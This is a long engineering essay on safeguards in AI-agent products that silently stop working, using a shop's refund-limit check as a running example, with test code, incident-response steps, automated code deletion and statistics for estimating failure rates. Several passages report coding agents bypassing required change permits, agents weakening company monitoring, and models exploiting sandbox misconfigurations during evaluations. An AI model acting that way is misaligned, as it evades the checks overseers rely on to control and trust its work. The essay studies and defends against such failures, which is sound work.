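Some kinds of refactoring are riskier than others. *When does a Refactoring Induce Bugs?* (De Lucia, 2012) examined three Java programs across 63 releases. A tool detected 15,008 refactorings, manual checks confirmed 12,922 of them, and an algorithm traced later bug fixes back to the confirmed ones. Refactorings that rearranged class hierarchies, such as moving a method from a specialised class into the general class above it, caused faults very frequently, while some other kinds were unlikely to do harm.

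That result plausibly applies to safeguards. Suppose the shop has separate classes for card refunds and gift-card refunds, and only the card-refund class checks the amount. An engineer who merges the two methods into a shared parent class has to choose one version, and might choose the gift-card version because it is shorter, which would remove the check from card refunds.

Some researchers have found that refactoring seldom causes bugs, and others that it often does, including when engineers mix it with other changes in the same commit. The Java study's method starts from bugs that somebody fixed, so it would miss a refactoring that disabled a check without anyone noticing.

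### Changes written by coding agents

A coding agent can preserve a safeguard only if it finds the safeguard and uses it correctly. *A.S.E 2.0* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents do this when writing new code. Its 145 tasks come from real security flaws in 51 open-source projects. For each task, the researchers removed the code that had contained the flaw, described what it should do without mentioning security, and had a model write a replacement. They then tested whether the new code worked and whether it had the original flaw.

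Three combinations of agent software and model attempted every task three times, for 1,305 runs. The agents could search the whole project, including any code that enforced its security rules, but they read the relevant safeguard in only 27 to 36 percent of runs, depending on the combination. Just 9 percent of search queries named a security concept, or 13 percent if the researchers counted security intent regardless of wording. Most named functional things such as a file format.

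When the agent read the safeguard and used it, it produced secure code in 34.5 percent of runs, compared with 12.7 percent when it hadn't read the safeguard. In 41 percent of the runs where the agent found a safeguard, it didn't use it. These comparisons can't establish cause and effect, since the agents may have found safeguards more often on easier tasks.

In a separate experiment without agents, Yu and colleagues controlled which code the models received. When the method of choosing it favoured security, models left out the safeguard less often, but they more often ignored or misapplied one they had been given:

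| Fault in code that worked but was insecure | Ordinary context, per 100 attempts | Security context, per 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No adequate safeguard in the code supplied | 20.6 | 12.3 |
| Safeguard supplied but unused or misused | 10.7 | 21.3 |

The overall share of working but insecure code fell only from 44.9 to 42.6 percent. In one task, from the medical-records program OpenEMR, the code had to confirm that a user was allowed to amend a patient's record. Even when the researchers supplied the exact rule, four of 18 attempts checked the permission only after processing the request, so a reviewer skimming for a permission check would still have found one.

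Two smaller results apply directly to refactoring. Giving a safeguard a neutral name throughout the project lowered the rate of secure code by 3.1 percentage points overall and by 4.6 points on web tasks. So renaming `check_refund` to `process_step` makes a model less likely to use it properly. Adding one example of similar code without the safeguard raised the rate of working but insecure code by 6.3 points, even when the model could still see the safeguard, so once the shop's code has one unguarded executor, a coding agent may well copy it.

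The study tested agents writing new code, whereas an agent refactoring `refunds.py` will at least have the file open. The agents used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4, and stronger models now exist that may do better. But the engineer's mistake in the executor was similar to what the study measured, because the engineer wrote new code in one file without looking at a check in another.

Instructions alone may not keep safeguards in place during refactoring. *Opt-In Isn't a Guardrail* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes building an app for live-music fans with coding agents. Every change needed a permit, a file that stated the change's scope and risk and pointed to evidence such as test results. The agents still skipped, broke or bypassed the permit nine times, and all nine cases ended up in the main code.

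Meiklejohn responded to each failure with another repair, and an agent wrote most of them. Several repairs added firmer wording to the agents' instructions. Another was a script that checked for the permit before an agent submitted its work, but it ran only on computers where somebody had installed it. The script also checked the files on the computer instead of the version the agent was submitting. A later repair changed a file each time it ran and then blocked the submission because a file had changed, so nobody could submit anything.

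Even once the permits were in order, a change with a valid permit broke the app. It passed its tests, but the tests covered only the loading screen, and the page went blank after it loaded. This happened during a concert, and undoing the change the normal way would have meant waiting about ten minutes for the same checks, so Meiklejohn rolled it back directly at the hosting service.

This is one developer's experience with one app, but the faults are ordinary engineering ones. The checks were optional, ran on the wrong version, or confirmed that a document existed instead of testing the page, so they would have failed for a hurried human too.

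ABC News reported in October 2026 that OpenAI agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's monitoring. A coding agent should therefore not be able to change merge checks as part of the same work those checks are meant to examine.

### Moving the refund agent to a new executor

Suppose the shop could redo the executor project, starting with the chat window and the email channel both on the old executor and the refund check working.

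Before anyone writes new code, the team pins the safeguard with a test of what it does now:

```
def test_refund_limit_on_every_route():
    for entry in [chat_api, email_worker]:
        provider = fake_payment_provider()
        send_tool_call(entry, "refund", order, 30)
        send_tool_call(entry, "refund", order, 340)
        assert provider.amounts_paid == [30]
```

The $30 refund is a control, like the $1 refund in the probes. The test starts at the entry points and ends at the payment provider, so it doesn't depend on how the functions in between are organized, which the refactoring will change. The test has to pass on the old code first, and a mutation test can confirm that it fails without the limit. The fraud check needs a similar test.

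After that, no single change may edit both the pinned test and the code it covers. Otherwise an engineer or agent whose refactoring breaks the test can "update" it to match the new code. If finance wants a different limit, the new number can go through as its own change, where the reviewer has only a few lines to read.

Next comes a structural rule, which the build checks at every merge. The shop's design allows only `refunds.py` to use the payment client:

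```
def test_only_refunds_module_uses_payments():
    for file in source_files():
        if file.name != "refunds.py" and uses(file, "payments"):
            fail(file.name + ": call refunds.issue_refund instead")
```

*Understanding Software Architecture Erosion* calls this conformance checking. Of the 73 papers it reviewed, 25 detect erosion by comparing the code with the intended design, and 14 of those use conformance checking. It lists 35 tools for detecting erosion, about half of them open source, but a rule this simple needs only a short script.

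The rule would have stopped the original mistake, because the engineer had to mention `payments` in the executor's file to put `payments.refund` in the tool table. Unlike a search for dominance, checking for that mention doesn't require working out which function the table will run. The error message also includes instructions for what the engineer or agent should do instead.

The overnight job, which calls `payments.refund` directly, would need a listed exception. The rule would miss code that builds the name `payments` at runtime, and it does not check what happens inside `refunds.py`.

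A third measure covers the inside of that file. The function that pays can require proof that the check ran:

```
_KEY = object()                     # used only in refunds.py

class ApprovedRefund:
    def __init__(self, order, amount, key):
        if key is not _KEY:
            raise TypeError("call approve() instead")
        self.order = order
        self.amount = amount

def approve(order, amount):
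    if check_refund(order, amount) != ALLOW:
        raise RefundBlocked()
    return ApprovedRefund(order, amount, _KEY)

def pay(approved):
    if not isinstance(approved, ApprovedRefund):
        raise TypeError("pay() needs an approved refund")
    payments.refund(approved.order, approved.amount)

def issue_refund(order, amount):
    pay(approve(order, amount))
```

`ApprovedRefund` is a check-carrying type, a kind of value that the program can create only after a check has passed. If an engineer now puts `pay` in the tool table, the executor will call it with an order and an amount instead of an `ApprovedRefund`, and Python will raise an error. The mistake will stop refunds instead of letting them all through, so the shop will soon notice.

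The forgotten `await` also no longer costs the shop money. Python returns a placeholder that doesn't equal ALLOW, so `approve` raises `RefundBlocked` every time. Because the approval contains the amount, making it read-only prevents anyone from checking a $190 refund and then adding shipping before paying it. `pay` should also refuse to use the same approval twice.

Python does not prevent other files from using `_KEY`, so the structural rule should forbid them from mentioning it. In languages such as Rust or Java, the compiler can enforce this restriction, so the mistaken table entry would not compile. However, types cannot guarantee that the check itself works. If the fraud service is gone and the handler returns a score of zero, `approve` will issue a valid approval to a fraudster.

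The team should also write down why the safeguard exists, and put the explanation where people will be working when they need it. The engineer who wrote the executor had no reason to open `check_refund`, so a comment there would have gone unread. A better place is beside the payment client:

```
# Pays real money. A language model chooses the order and amount,
# so every call must come from refunds.pay().
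# Proof: test_refund_limit_on_every_route. Owner: finance.
def refund(order, amount):
```

The comment helps a careful reader, human or model, understand why refunds take such a roundabout route. It also gives a reviewer grounds to object when somebody proposes to simplify that route. But it won't stop anyone from making the change, as Meiklejohn's instructions to agents show.

With these in place, the migration can go ahead in small steps. The team first adds `ApprovedRefund` to the old executor and releases it, so that problems with the type are easy to tell from problems with the new executor. It then builds the new executor with `issue_refund` in its tool table, moves the chat window to it, and runs the probes on the live servers. The team moves email a few days later, and finally removes the old executor in a separate change.

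Someone other than the author should review each step that touches the safeguard. The original executor didn't change any of `check_refund`, so a rule that watched only that function would not have triggered a review. Changes to any file that uses the payment client, handles a refund request or defines the tool table should trigger one, as should changes to the pinned tests, the structural rules and the safeguard register. OpenSSH's experience suggests also reviewing any merge in which someone had to resolve conflicting changes by hand.

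Short diffs also help reviewers, because two missing lines are easier to spot among 20 than among 500, although Miller is right that a large diff isn't itself a sign of a mistake. An engineer can put pure moves and renames in one commit and changes in behaviour in another, to keep the second short.

### Keeping up with many merges a day

Coding agents can produce changes faster than people can read them. At 40 merges a day and 15 minutes each, careful review would take ten hours a day. If one merge in 20 touches a refund route, reviewing only those would take half an hour a day.

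| Practice | Cost of each merge | Use at 40 merges a day |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned test | Seconds or minutes of computing | Every merge |
| Structural rule | Seconds of computing | Every merge |
| Check-carrying type | None, once it is in place | Always in force |
| Stated reason | None, unless the safeguard changes | Helps readers but can't block a merge |
| Separate review | About 15 minutes of a person's time | Only merges that touch a listed file |

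The tests and rules have to run on the server that accepts merges, because developers can skip checks on their own computers. They also have to run on the combined code. Suppose one agent adds a returns form that sends refunds through the old executor, while another finds that nothing uses that executor any more and removes the executor's check. Each change is safe alone and passes its tests, but together they create an unguarded route. A merge queue, which tests each change on top of the ones accepted before it, would catch this if the pinned test covered the new form. To make sure it does, the test should take its entry points from the generated register.

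The checks must also let the team undo a bad release quickly. Meiklejohn and Cloudflare each found that their own procedures hindered them during an outage. Cloudflare's plan for reversing a firewall rule required building the whole firewall twice, and the outage had locked some engineers out of the systems they needed. The shop can let staff return to any version that has already passed the merge checks without rerunning them, and can rehearse doing so. An older version may lack a safeguard added since or use a setting's old name, so the team should run the refund probes as soon as the rollback finishes.

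## What to do on finding a vestigial safeguard

Suppose the shop sends its first probe, and the chat agent pays a $201 refund. Finding the fault may take only minutes, but the shop also has to deal with whatever the agent did while the limit was off. The steps, in order, are:

1. Restore the protection, or stop the protected action.
2. Date the failure from the version history and configuration logs.
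3. Search what happened during the latent period.
4. Look for the same fault elsewhere.
5. Correct any safety claim that relied on the safeguard.
6. Repair, replace or delete the safeguard.

The lasting repair comes last because the search may change what it should be. A temporary fix is enough for the first step.

### Stopping the action first

Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues the certificates websites use to prove their identity to browsers, has published several responses of this kind. A domain's owner can publish a CAA record, which lists the organisations allowed to issue certificates for the domain. Let's Encrypt checks this record when it confirms that a customer controls the domain, and must check it again before issuing the certificate if more than eight hours have passed. *2020.02.29 CAA Rechecking Bug* (2020) describes a fault in the second check. If a request covered ten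 domains that needed rechecking, the software picked one and checked it ten times.

Engineers confirmed the bug at 03:08, stopped issuing certificates at 03:10, and started again after releasing a fix at 05:22. Let's Encrypt's *2018.05.18 CAA tag value case sensitivity incident* (2018) describes a slower response two years earlier. At 12:45, an outsider reported that the software ignored CAA tags containing capital letters. The engineers had a reviewed fix by 13:28 but kept issuing certificates with the faulty software until 14:45, two hours after the report.

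The shop can shut down less than Let's Encrypt did, by turning off refunds in the chat window and leaving email refunds and order look-ups running. If it already knows the cause, it can restore the limit and run the probes again. Before restarting anything, it should save the effective configuration, because a restart may erase the only record of the values the program was using.

### Looking back over 90 days of refunds

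The chat agent's servers have no `REFUND_LIMIT`, although the email worker has one. On March 2, according to the version history, an engineer merged the change that moved the limit to a variable. The deployment log shows that the change reached the chat servers on March 4, and the configuration log shows that nobody ever set the variable there. The failure therefore began on March 4, 90 days before the probe found it on June 2. The verdict log is consistent with this date, since its last "over limit" entry from the chat window is from March 3. If the shop couldn't date the change, it would have to search back to the last proof in the safeguard register that the limit worked.

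The payment provider's statement lists 12,000 chat refunds in those 90 days, of which 140 were above $200. Staff review all 140. At ten minutes each, this takes about 23 hours.

| What staff find | Refunds | What the shop does |
|---|---|---|
| The shop owed the customer the full amount | 118 | Nothing |
| The agent paid more than the shop owed | 17 | Corrects its accounts and decides whether to ask for the difference |
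| The customer appears to have lied | 5 | Tries to recover the money |

The shop should report both that 140 refunds broke its rule and that 22 of them were wrong. It shouldn't reverse all 140, since most of those customers were entitled to their money.

Let's Encrypt faced a similar choice on a much larger scale. The bug dated from July 2019 and may have affected about 3 million active certificates. Industry rules required Let's Encrypt to revoke them all within days, although most posed no security risk. It prioritized 445 certificates whose domains had CAA records forbidding it to issue them. By the deadline it had revoked 56 percent of the affected certificates, mostly ones that customers had already replaced. Let's Encrypt told Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, that revoking certificates still in use would teach people to ignore security warnings. The last affected certificates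 expired or were revoked almost three months later.

### If the logs were lost with the check

Suppose `check_refund` had also written the shop's record of each refund, and this record stopped on March 4 as well. Staff could still identify all 140 large refunds from the provider's statement. But if the shop keeps conversations for only 30 days, they could read what the customer told the agent in only about 47 cases. For the other 93, they would have to work from the orders.

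The search would be much harder if the shop had paid in store credit, with no outside provider, and had kept only a list of the 12,000 orders. Staff would have to ask customers what they received. In a random sample of 300 orders, they would expect to find three or four of the 140 large refunds. That is enough to estimate the scale of the problem, but it leaves about 136 unidentified. If the sample contained none, staff could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that there were at most about 118 large refunds among the 12,000 orders. To lower that limit below 12, they would need about 2,650 answers with no large refunds.

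Let's Encrypt had this problem in 2018. Its logs did not preserve capital letters in CAA tags, so it couldn't use them to tell which other certificates the bug had affected. It planned instead to scan the current records of every domain it had issued for in the past 90 days, but such a scan can miss a domain whose owner has since changed the record. Let's Encrypt also decided to log CAA records before processing them. The shop should log the amount the agent asked for before any code converts or rounds it.

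A log can also have gaps while logging is on. Another certificate issuer, Certainly, reported in 2026 that 5,868 certificates lacked some or all of their audit log entries. It had issued them during a capacity test at 280 to 360 a second, and that rate overloaded the channel that carried log messages. It discovered the gap during its annual audit. The daily comparison with the payment provider's statement would reveal such a gap in the shop's log. If the shop can't reconstruct part of the period, it should say so in its report instead of stating that it found no misuse.

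### The same fault elsewhere, and the claims that need correcting

The search for similar faults should look for others with the same cause. In this case, the shop would look for other safety settings that the email worker has and the chat servers lack, and for other safeguards that switch off when a variable is missing. If it checked only other refund limits, it would overlook a missing setting that turned off the approval for deleting customer accounts.

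After the July incidents in an outside partner's test environment, Anthropic ran automated monitors over transcripts of its own recent evaluations. It found various misconfigurations that models had used, none of which led to a compromise of systems outside the sandbox. It found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox tooling to reach outside resources it wasn't supposed to. Other organisations' faults are also worth checking. For example, a 2025 Let's Encrypt incident report lists related incidents, including one at Telekom Security. If the shop's own list contains an earlier fault with the same cause, the earlier repair was probably too narrow.

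Next, the shop should find out who relied on the limit. Finance may have described it in a yearly report on controls, or a salesperson may have described it to a business customer. A correction can be short:

> From March 4 to June 2, the chat agent had no refund limit. It paid 140 refunds above $200, of which 22 were wrong. The limit has been working again since June 2.

The shop should correct the claim even if the search finds no harm, as Anthropic did with its risk rating after the gap in its classifiers. Mozilla's rules required Let's Encrypt to list its incomplete revocation as a finding in its next audit statement.

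### Whether to repair or delete

A good reason to delete a check that does nothing is that it misleads people. A reviewer who sees `check_refund` may approve a risky change because the function seems to cover it, and an auditor who asks for evidence of a refund limit may accept the function as proof. Dead code can also start running again, as Power Peg did at Knight Capital.

The danger that a check was meant to prevent may remain after the check has stopped working. The code may also be the only record of why somebody thought the check was necessary. Version control keeps deleted code, but an engineer has to know the check existed to look for it there.

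The team can require anyone who wants to delete a safeguard to first name the danger it was meant to prevent and what now protects against that danger.

| Danger | What covers it now | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Still exists | Nothing, but the old check can work again | Repair it |
| Still exists | Nothing, and the old check can't work again | Replace it |
| Still exists | Another safeguard that has passed a probe | Delete it |
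| No longer exists | Nothing needs to | Delete it and record why the danger has gone |
| Nobody knows | Unknown | Treat the danger as real until somebody finds out |

The missing refund limit belongs in the first row and the fraud check, whose service has gone, in the second. For the third row, the shop should run the probe in staging with the old check removed, because otherwise the old check might be what stops the refund. The record of the deletion could be:

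```
delete: refund_limit
danger: agent pays out large sums by mistake
covered_by: payment provider rejects refunds above $50
proof: provider rejected a $201 refund in staging, June 9
agreed_by: finance
```

If the provider later raises its limit, somebody who searches for "refund" will at least find out that the shop was relying on it.

Repairing or replacing the safeguard may take weeks. Until that is done, the register should list the safeguard as not in force, and the code should carry the same warning.

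### How Meta, Google and Uber delete code automatically

Large companies delete too much code to hold a meeting about each function. *Code Improvement Practices at Meta*, a 2025 study, found that more than 14 percent of the company's code changes were explicitly for improvement, which includes deleting dead code. At that rate, a company with 40 merges a day would have five or six improvement changes daily.

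Meta's *Automating dead code cleanup* (2023) describes SCARF, a system that maps which parts of the company's code depend on which others. SCARF adds evidence from production, such as which web addresses receive requests. Every day it looks for code that nothing live can reach and writes change requests to delete it. In five years, it deleted more than 100 million lines in over 370,000 change requests. (The abstract of *Dead Code Removal at Meta* (2023) gives 104 million lines for the last year alone, which conflicts with the five-year figure.)

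Meta's SCARF also searches for the code's name as plain text, in case a program builds the call at run time. Engineers review the deletion requests, except in some languages where Meta trusts the analysis enough to merge them automatically. Some wrong deletions have reached production.

SCARF is more careful with stored data. According to Meta's *Automating data removal* (2023), it notifies the team responsible, waits, and then blocks all reads and writes as a trial run, even if the team hasn't acknowledged the notice. If nobody objects during a second wait, it deletes the data, though for many systems backups remain available for a while.

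Norman (2023) reports that Google's system, Sensenmann, submits over 1,000 deletion changes a week and has deleted nearly 5 percent of Google's C++ code. It looks for libraries that no program includes and for programs that nobody has run for a long time. It identifies the unused programs from a log entry that each internal program writes when it starts. Like the search for dead callers, it ignores test runs. Sensenmann tries to delete each test together with the library it tests. Engineers review the changes, and a blocklist protects exceptions such as programs that run where Google can't log them.

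Uber's tool Piranha removes old feature flags. *Introducing Piranha* (Barik, Ramanathan and Sridharan, 2020) reports that it had removed around 2,000 of them. Piranha looks for flags that are fully on or fully off and that nobody has changed for a set period, such as eight weeks. It then makes the current value permanent, deletes the code for the other value along with its tests, and sends the change to the flag's author, who can reject it, for example because the flag is an emergency kill switch.

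*A Lightweight Polyglot Code Transformation Language* (Ketkar, Ramos and colleagues, 2024) reports that Piranha's successor produced 4,701 flag-removal requests between April and November 2023, and that Uber merged 1,431 of them. Of the 1,727 that reviewers had acted on by then, they abandoned 182, about one in ten, because the flag was still needed. In a sample of 233 requests that failed automated checks, 23 had deleted too much code and no longer compiled. But a compiler won't catch the clean removal of a whole safeguard, because the remaining program is still valid.

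### Why these tools need an exception for safeguards

A working safeguard may run very rarely. Meta's *Automating product deprecation* (2023) states the general rule that an asset with no sign of use is ready for automatic deletion. Suppose the shop has a web address that staff can call to stop all refunds during a wave of fraud. If they need it once a year on average, the chance that it receives no requests in eight weeks is e<sup>−56/365</sup>, or 86 percent. Over a full year, the chance is still 37 percent.

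The safety steps described above can also fail for safeguards in particular:

- If somebody turned the fraud check off with a flag and forgot about it, a tool like Piranha would propose making "off" permanent after eight weeks.
- If a tool deletes a check and its tests together, no test is left to fail.
- A trial block works only if somebody notices the errors. With the shop's original handler, blocking the fraud service would give every customer a score of zero, and nobody would object.

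The shop should therefore add every safeguard in the register to the deletion tool's blocklist, along with its tests, flags and dependencies. A blocklist alone would keep vestigial safeguards forever, though. When a listed safeguard looks unused, the tool should send the owner a task to probe it, because the safeguard may have lost its caller.

### Rules for coding agents that outlive their failures

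Teams accumulate instructions for coding agents much as they accumulate code. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) examined one developer's personal repository of documents and scripts that three agent tools edited. The October study covers six weeks and 118 recorded agent failures.

| Response to the failure | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Corrected the affected document or record, with no new rule | 57 |
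| Added or changed executable code, such as an automatic check | 38 |
| Added or changed a written rule | 23 |

The same kind of failure returned in 39 cases, and in eight it did not return for at least a week. The other 71 were too recent or too poorly recorded to judge. Outdated documentation was the largest category, with 48 incidents, although 35 of those came from a single day of audits.

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi tested whether old fixes were still needed by replaying five past failures on a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, three times with each fix and three times without. The model declined one task every time because another rule required it to put urgent deadlines first. Only one of the other four failures recurred: the model left outdated counts in the documentation in all three runs without an automatic check, but corrected them in both runs it completed with the check.

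The other three failures didn't occur even without their fixes, but only one of these replays tested whether a written rule was still necessary. In that one, the agent read the latest decision in a log without being told to. In another, a written ban on a punctuation mark remained in place, so the replay tested only the automatic check. In the third, the agent never tried the destructive command that a guard was meant to block. The same guard had blocked 13 of 19 recursive deletion commands in ordinary work, so removing it because of three runs that never triggered it would have been a mistake.

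Rules stayed in place after the failures they were written to prevent had stopped, because the setup had no automatic way to retire them. The rules grew from 4,921 words to 17,366 in 18 days. The developer then cut them by hand to 11,877 words, but they had grown back to 15,122 by the end of the study. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recommends recording which model made each rule necessary and setting a date to test the rule again.

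The replays cost only about $3.55 for 30 sessions, but three runs are too few to measure rare failures. If a failure doesn't occur in three runs, its true rate could still be as high as 63 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Lowering that upper limit to below 1 percent takes about 300 runs without a failure, which would cost roughly $35 at the same price. Three runs may be enough for a rule about punctuation. Before deleting a rule that stops an agent from wiping a database, a team should spend the $35 and also name what else would stop the agent.

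## Estimating what share of safeguards are vestigial

Nobody appears to have measured what share of the safeguards in AI products are vestigial. Cases such as the gap in Anthropic's classifiers show that the share isn't zero, but nothing published rules out 1 percent or 30 percent.

The closest studies do not measure how often safeguards in real products have stopped working. Toyoda and colleagues measured which actions a control checks in test deployments. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examines code that AI agents wrote and that passed its tests despite a security fault. In 21.2 percent of these failures, the agent had written an inadequate defence, and in 12.9 percent it had left out a control that the task required. These are shares of failures, so they would be the same whether one safeguard in ten was faulty or one in a thousand. They also concern new code, not checks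 that later stopped working.

Other figures can't supply this estimate either. The study of 157 agent projects counted visible mechanisms whether or not they worked, dead-code rates cover ordinary functions, and most misconfiguration figures come from problems that someone had already noticed.

The number of reported incidents depends on where people looked. Anthropic's first review of its cybersecurity tests found only three of the four incidents. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the AI agent used for that search missed a set of transcripts where the models also had internet access. Staff came across the set in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and found the fourth incident in it. A later scan of 481 million transcripts found no others as severe. Even a complete count of failures wouldn't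 give a failure rate, because companies don't publish how many safeguards could have failed.

### A measurement another team could repeat

The unit should be one safeguard for one protected action, so `check_refund` counts as two. If its fraud check also covered store credit, that would be a third. A study of several products could then proceed as follows:

1. Build an inventory for each product, starting from its protected actions.
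2. Have a computer choose safeguards from it at random. A team that makes its own choice will tend to pick the safeguards it knows best, which probably work.
3. Save the code version and effective configuration that day, and start testing at once. If teams have time to prepare, they will repair things, which is good for the products but bad for the estimate.
4. Ask two people to judge each safeguard against the four conditions without seeing each other's answers.
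5. Send a known-bad probe along every route to the action, except routes with an agreed exemption.
6. For each vestigial safeguard, record the kind of fault, whether the safeguard ever worked, when it failed and when somebody noticed.

A safeguard is live only if it passes on every route. Some safeguards will be impossible to probe safely, and the study should report these as undetermined instead of counting them as live.

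Two raters can appear to agree more than they do, because most safeguards will probably be live. Suppose one rater calls seven of 60 safeguards vestigial, the other calls six vestigial, and four are on both lists. The raters agree on 55 of the 60, or 92 percent. But if they had picked seven and six at random, they would still have agreed on about 48. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, compares their improvement on chance with the largest improvement possible:

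(55 − 48.4) / (60 − 48.4) = 0.57

That is only moderate agreement. The raters should discuss the five disputed safeguards, because the definition may be unclear in those cases, and use the probes to classify them. If two of the five turn out to be vestigial, the total is six.

A language model could serve as the second rater, but it has to work independently. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (Gurov, 2026) examined how long individual lines last in 120 TypeScript projects. To check the program that tracked the lines, Gurov labelled 100 of its decisions by hand. An AI assistant then reviewed the labels, and Gurov changed four. The assistant could see the original labels, so its review wasn't a second independent rating.

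Raters should examine "live" verdicts as carefully as "vestigial" ones. Gurov checked 200 lines that the program had classified. All 100 that it counted as deleted were gone, but so were 18 of the 100 that it counted as surviving. From all the checks, Gurov estimates that the program found about 73 percent of deletions. A safeguard audit is likely to err in the same direction, because a probe that misses a route will make a broken safeguard look live. If the audit also found only 73 percent of failures, finding six would imply about eight in total.

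### What six out of 60 shows

Six vestigial safeguards in a sample of 60 give an estimate of 10 percent, but another random sample would give a somewhat different number. The Wilson interval shows which true rates are reasonably compatible with the result. If x of n safeguards are vestigial and p = x/n, the interval is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence.

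| Vestigial safeguards | Estimate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 60 | 0% | 0% to 6.0% |
| 6 of 60 | 10% | 4.7% to 20.1% |
| 60 of 600 | 10% | 7.8% to 12.7% |

The simpler formula in many textbooks, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), works badly for small counts. If a sample of 60 safeguards has no failures, the formula gives an interval from zero to zero, even though some safeguards outside the sample could still be broken.

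When the sample contains no failures, only the upper limit matters, and it is easier to calculate directly. If the true rate is r, the chance of finding no failures in 60 is (1 − r)<sup>60</sup>, which is 5 percent when r is 4.9 percent. So even if all 60 sampled safeguards work, about one safeguard in 20 could still be vestigial. (This limit is lower than the table's 6.0 percent because it puts the whole 5 percent risk of error on one side.) Gurov found no errors among the 100 lines counted as deleted and used a limit of this kind to conclude that at most 3 percent of such verdicts were wrong.

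A company that has only 60 safeguards doesn't need an interval for its own product. It can test all of them.

These intervals also assume that safeguards fail independently, which is doubtful because a single new executor can disconnect every check on a route. The lines of code Gurov studied had a similar problem, since programmers tend to add and remove many lines together. Gurov tested whether 15 features of a line affected how soon somebody removed it. Accounting for similarities between lines from the same project made the confidence intervals 2.4 to 19 times as wide, and nine effects were no longer significant.

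For safeguards, suppose the study takes five from each of 12 products. Let ρ measure how alike safeguards in the same product are, from 0 for no more alike than any others to 1 for identical. The sample then carries as much information as

60 / (1 + (5 − 1)ρ)

independent safeguards. If ρ is 0.5, that is only 20, and the interval around 10 percent widens to between 2.8 and 30 percent. Nobody knows the real value of ρ, so a study should take a few safeguards from many products rather than many from a few.

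### How the denominator changes the answer

Suppose the 60 safeguards have 150 routes in total. Two of the six vestigial safeguards have two routes each and fail on both. The other four each fail on one route but work on their others. The six come from five of the 12 products.

| What the study counts | Result | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards that fail on at least one route | 6 of 60 | 10% |
| Safeguards that fail on every route | 2 of 60 | 3.3% |
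| Routes where a safeguard fails | 8 of 150 | 5.3% |
| Products with a failure among the five safeguards tested | 5 of 12 | 42% |

The first row fits the definition of a vestigial safeguard, because a live one has to cover every route. The last row depends heavily on how many safeguards the study tests in each product. Even if each safeguard has only an independent 10 percent chance of being vestigial, a product with 30 safeguards has a 96 percent chance (1 − 0.9<sup>30</sup>) of having at least one vestigial safeguard.

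A company can also lower its rate by deleting vestigial safeguards, which makes the dangerous actions no safer. Deleting three of the six, for example, lowers the rate from 10 percent to 5.3 percent (three of 57). A company that publishes its rate should therefore also report how many safeguards it has deleted since the last count and how many actions that are supposed to be protected have no working safeguard.

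Undetermined safeguards belong in the denominator. If five of the 54 apparently live ones could not be probed, between 10 percent (six of 60) and 18 percent (11 of 60) of the sample is vestigial. Leaving those five out would give a single figure of 11 percent (six of 55) and hide the uncertainty.

### How quickly safeguards fail

The share of safeguards that are vestigial on a given day depends both on how often they fail and on how long the failures last. If working safeguards fail at a constant rate λ, and each failure lasts for an average time L before somebody repairs it, the long-run share is

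λL / (1 + λL)

Suppose λ is 0.13 a year. If failures last 11 months, as the gap in Anthropic's classifiers did, about 11 percent of safeguards will be vestigial at any time. If a company finds and repairs each failure in a week, the share is 0.25 percent. Two companies that break their safeguards equally often can therefore have vestigial shares that differ by a factor of about 40.

A one-day audit also over-represents faults with long latent periods. A fault that lasts a year is 52 times as likely to be present on the day of the audit as one that lasts a week.

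To estimate λ, the researchers have to follow safeguards over time. Suppose they probe the 54 live ones from the sample at the end of each quarter for a year. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that teams delete safeguards only immediately after a successful probe.

| Quarter | Working at the start | Failed | Deleted while working |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 48 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 44 | 2 | 2 |
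| 4 | 40 | 1 | 3 |

Survival analysis, a set of statistical methods for the time until an event, deals with data like these. The Kaplan–Meier method multiplies together the share that survived each quarter:

(52/54) × (47/48) × (42/44) × (39/40) = 0.878

So about 12 percent of safeguards fail within a year, provided nobody deletes them first.

After the last deletions, 36 safeguards are still working. Statisticians call these censored, because we know only that they lasted at least a year. Leaving them out and averaging the lifetimes of the six that failed would give a result that is far too short. For example, if safeguards last ten years on average and we follow new ones for two years, those that fail in that time will have lasted just under one year on average. In one of Gurov's samples, about three-quarters of the lines remained at the end. An analysis of only the removed lines found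 one significant effect, whereas a survival model that used all the lines found six.

**Failures between two tests.** If a safeguard passes a probe on March 31 and fails one on June 30, it broke at some point between those dates. Recording June 30 as the date of failure would make the safeguard's life look about six weeks too long on average. The table avoids this by counting failures per quarter. If products have different test dates, each failure can contribute the probability that it happened between the last passed test, at time a, and the first failed one, at time b:

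e<sup>−λa</sup> − e<sup>−λb</sup>

A safeguard last seen working at time c contributes e<sup>−λc</sup>. The best estimate of λ is the value that maximizes the product of all these terms, here about 0.13 a year. The shop needs this rate to decide how often to send its probes, and so far it has only assumed one failure a year. Where configuration logs give the exact day of a failure, the researchers should use that day instead.

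Twelve safeguards were deleted while they still worked, so they could no longer fail. If the researchers counted deletions as failures, the yearly rate would be 33 percent (18 of 54). If they dropped the deleted safeguards from the study, it would be 14 percent (six of 42). Dividing the six failures by all 54 gives 11 percent, which correctly measures the share of the original safeguards that will break when teams also delete some. The Kaplan–Meier figure of 12 percent describes the risk to a safeguard that stays in the code.

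Gurov confused these two questions in an earlier version of the analysis. After a programmer rewrote a line, Gurov's program kept treating the original as a line that somebody could still delete. This affected about a fifth of the sample, for an average of 1,081 days per line. The error made lines with more tokens (words and symbols) seem to become safer from removal as they aged, but their advantage actually faded. Gurov found the mistake by comparing the database query with the definition in the paper.

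The 12 percent figure also depends on the assumption that teams don't delete safeguards that were about to fail. But a check that looks unused is more likely both to be broken and to be deleted. Teams should therefore probe each safeguard just before deleting it, and the study should count any that are already broken as failures.

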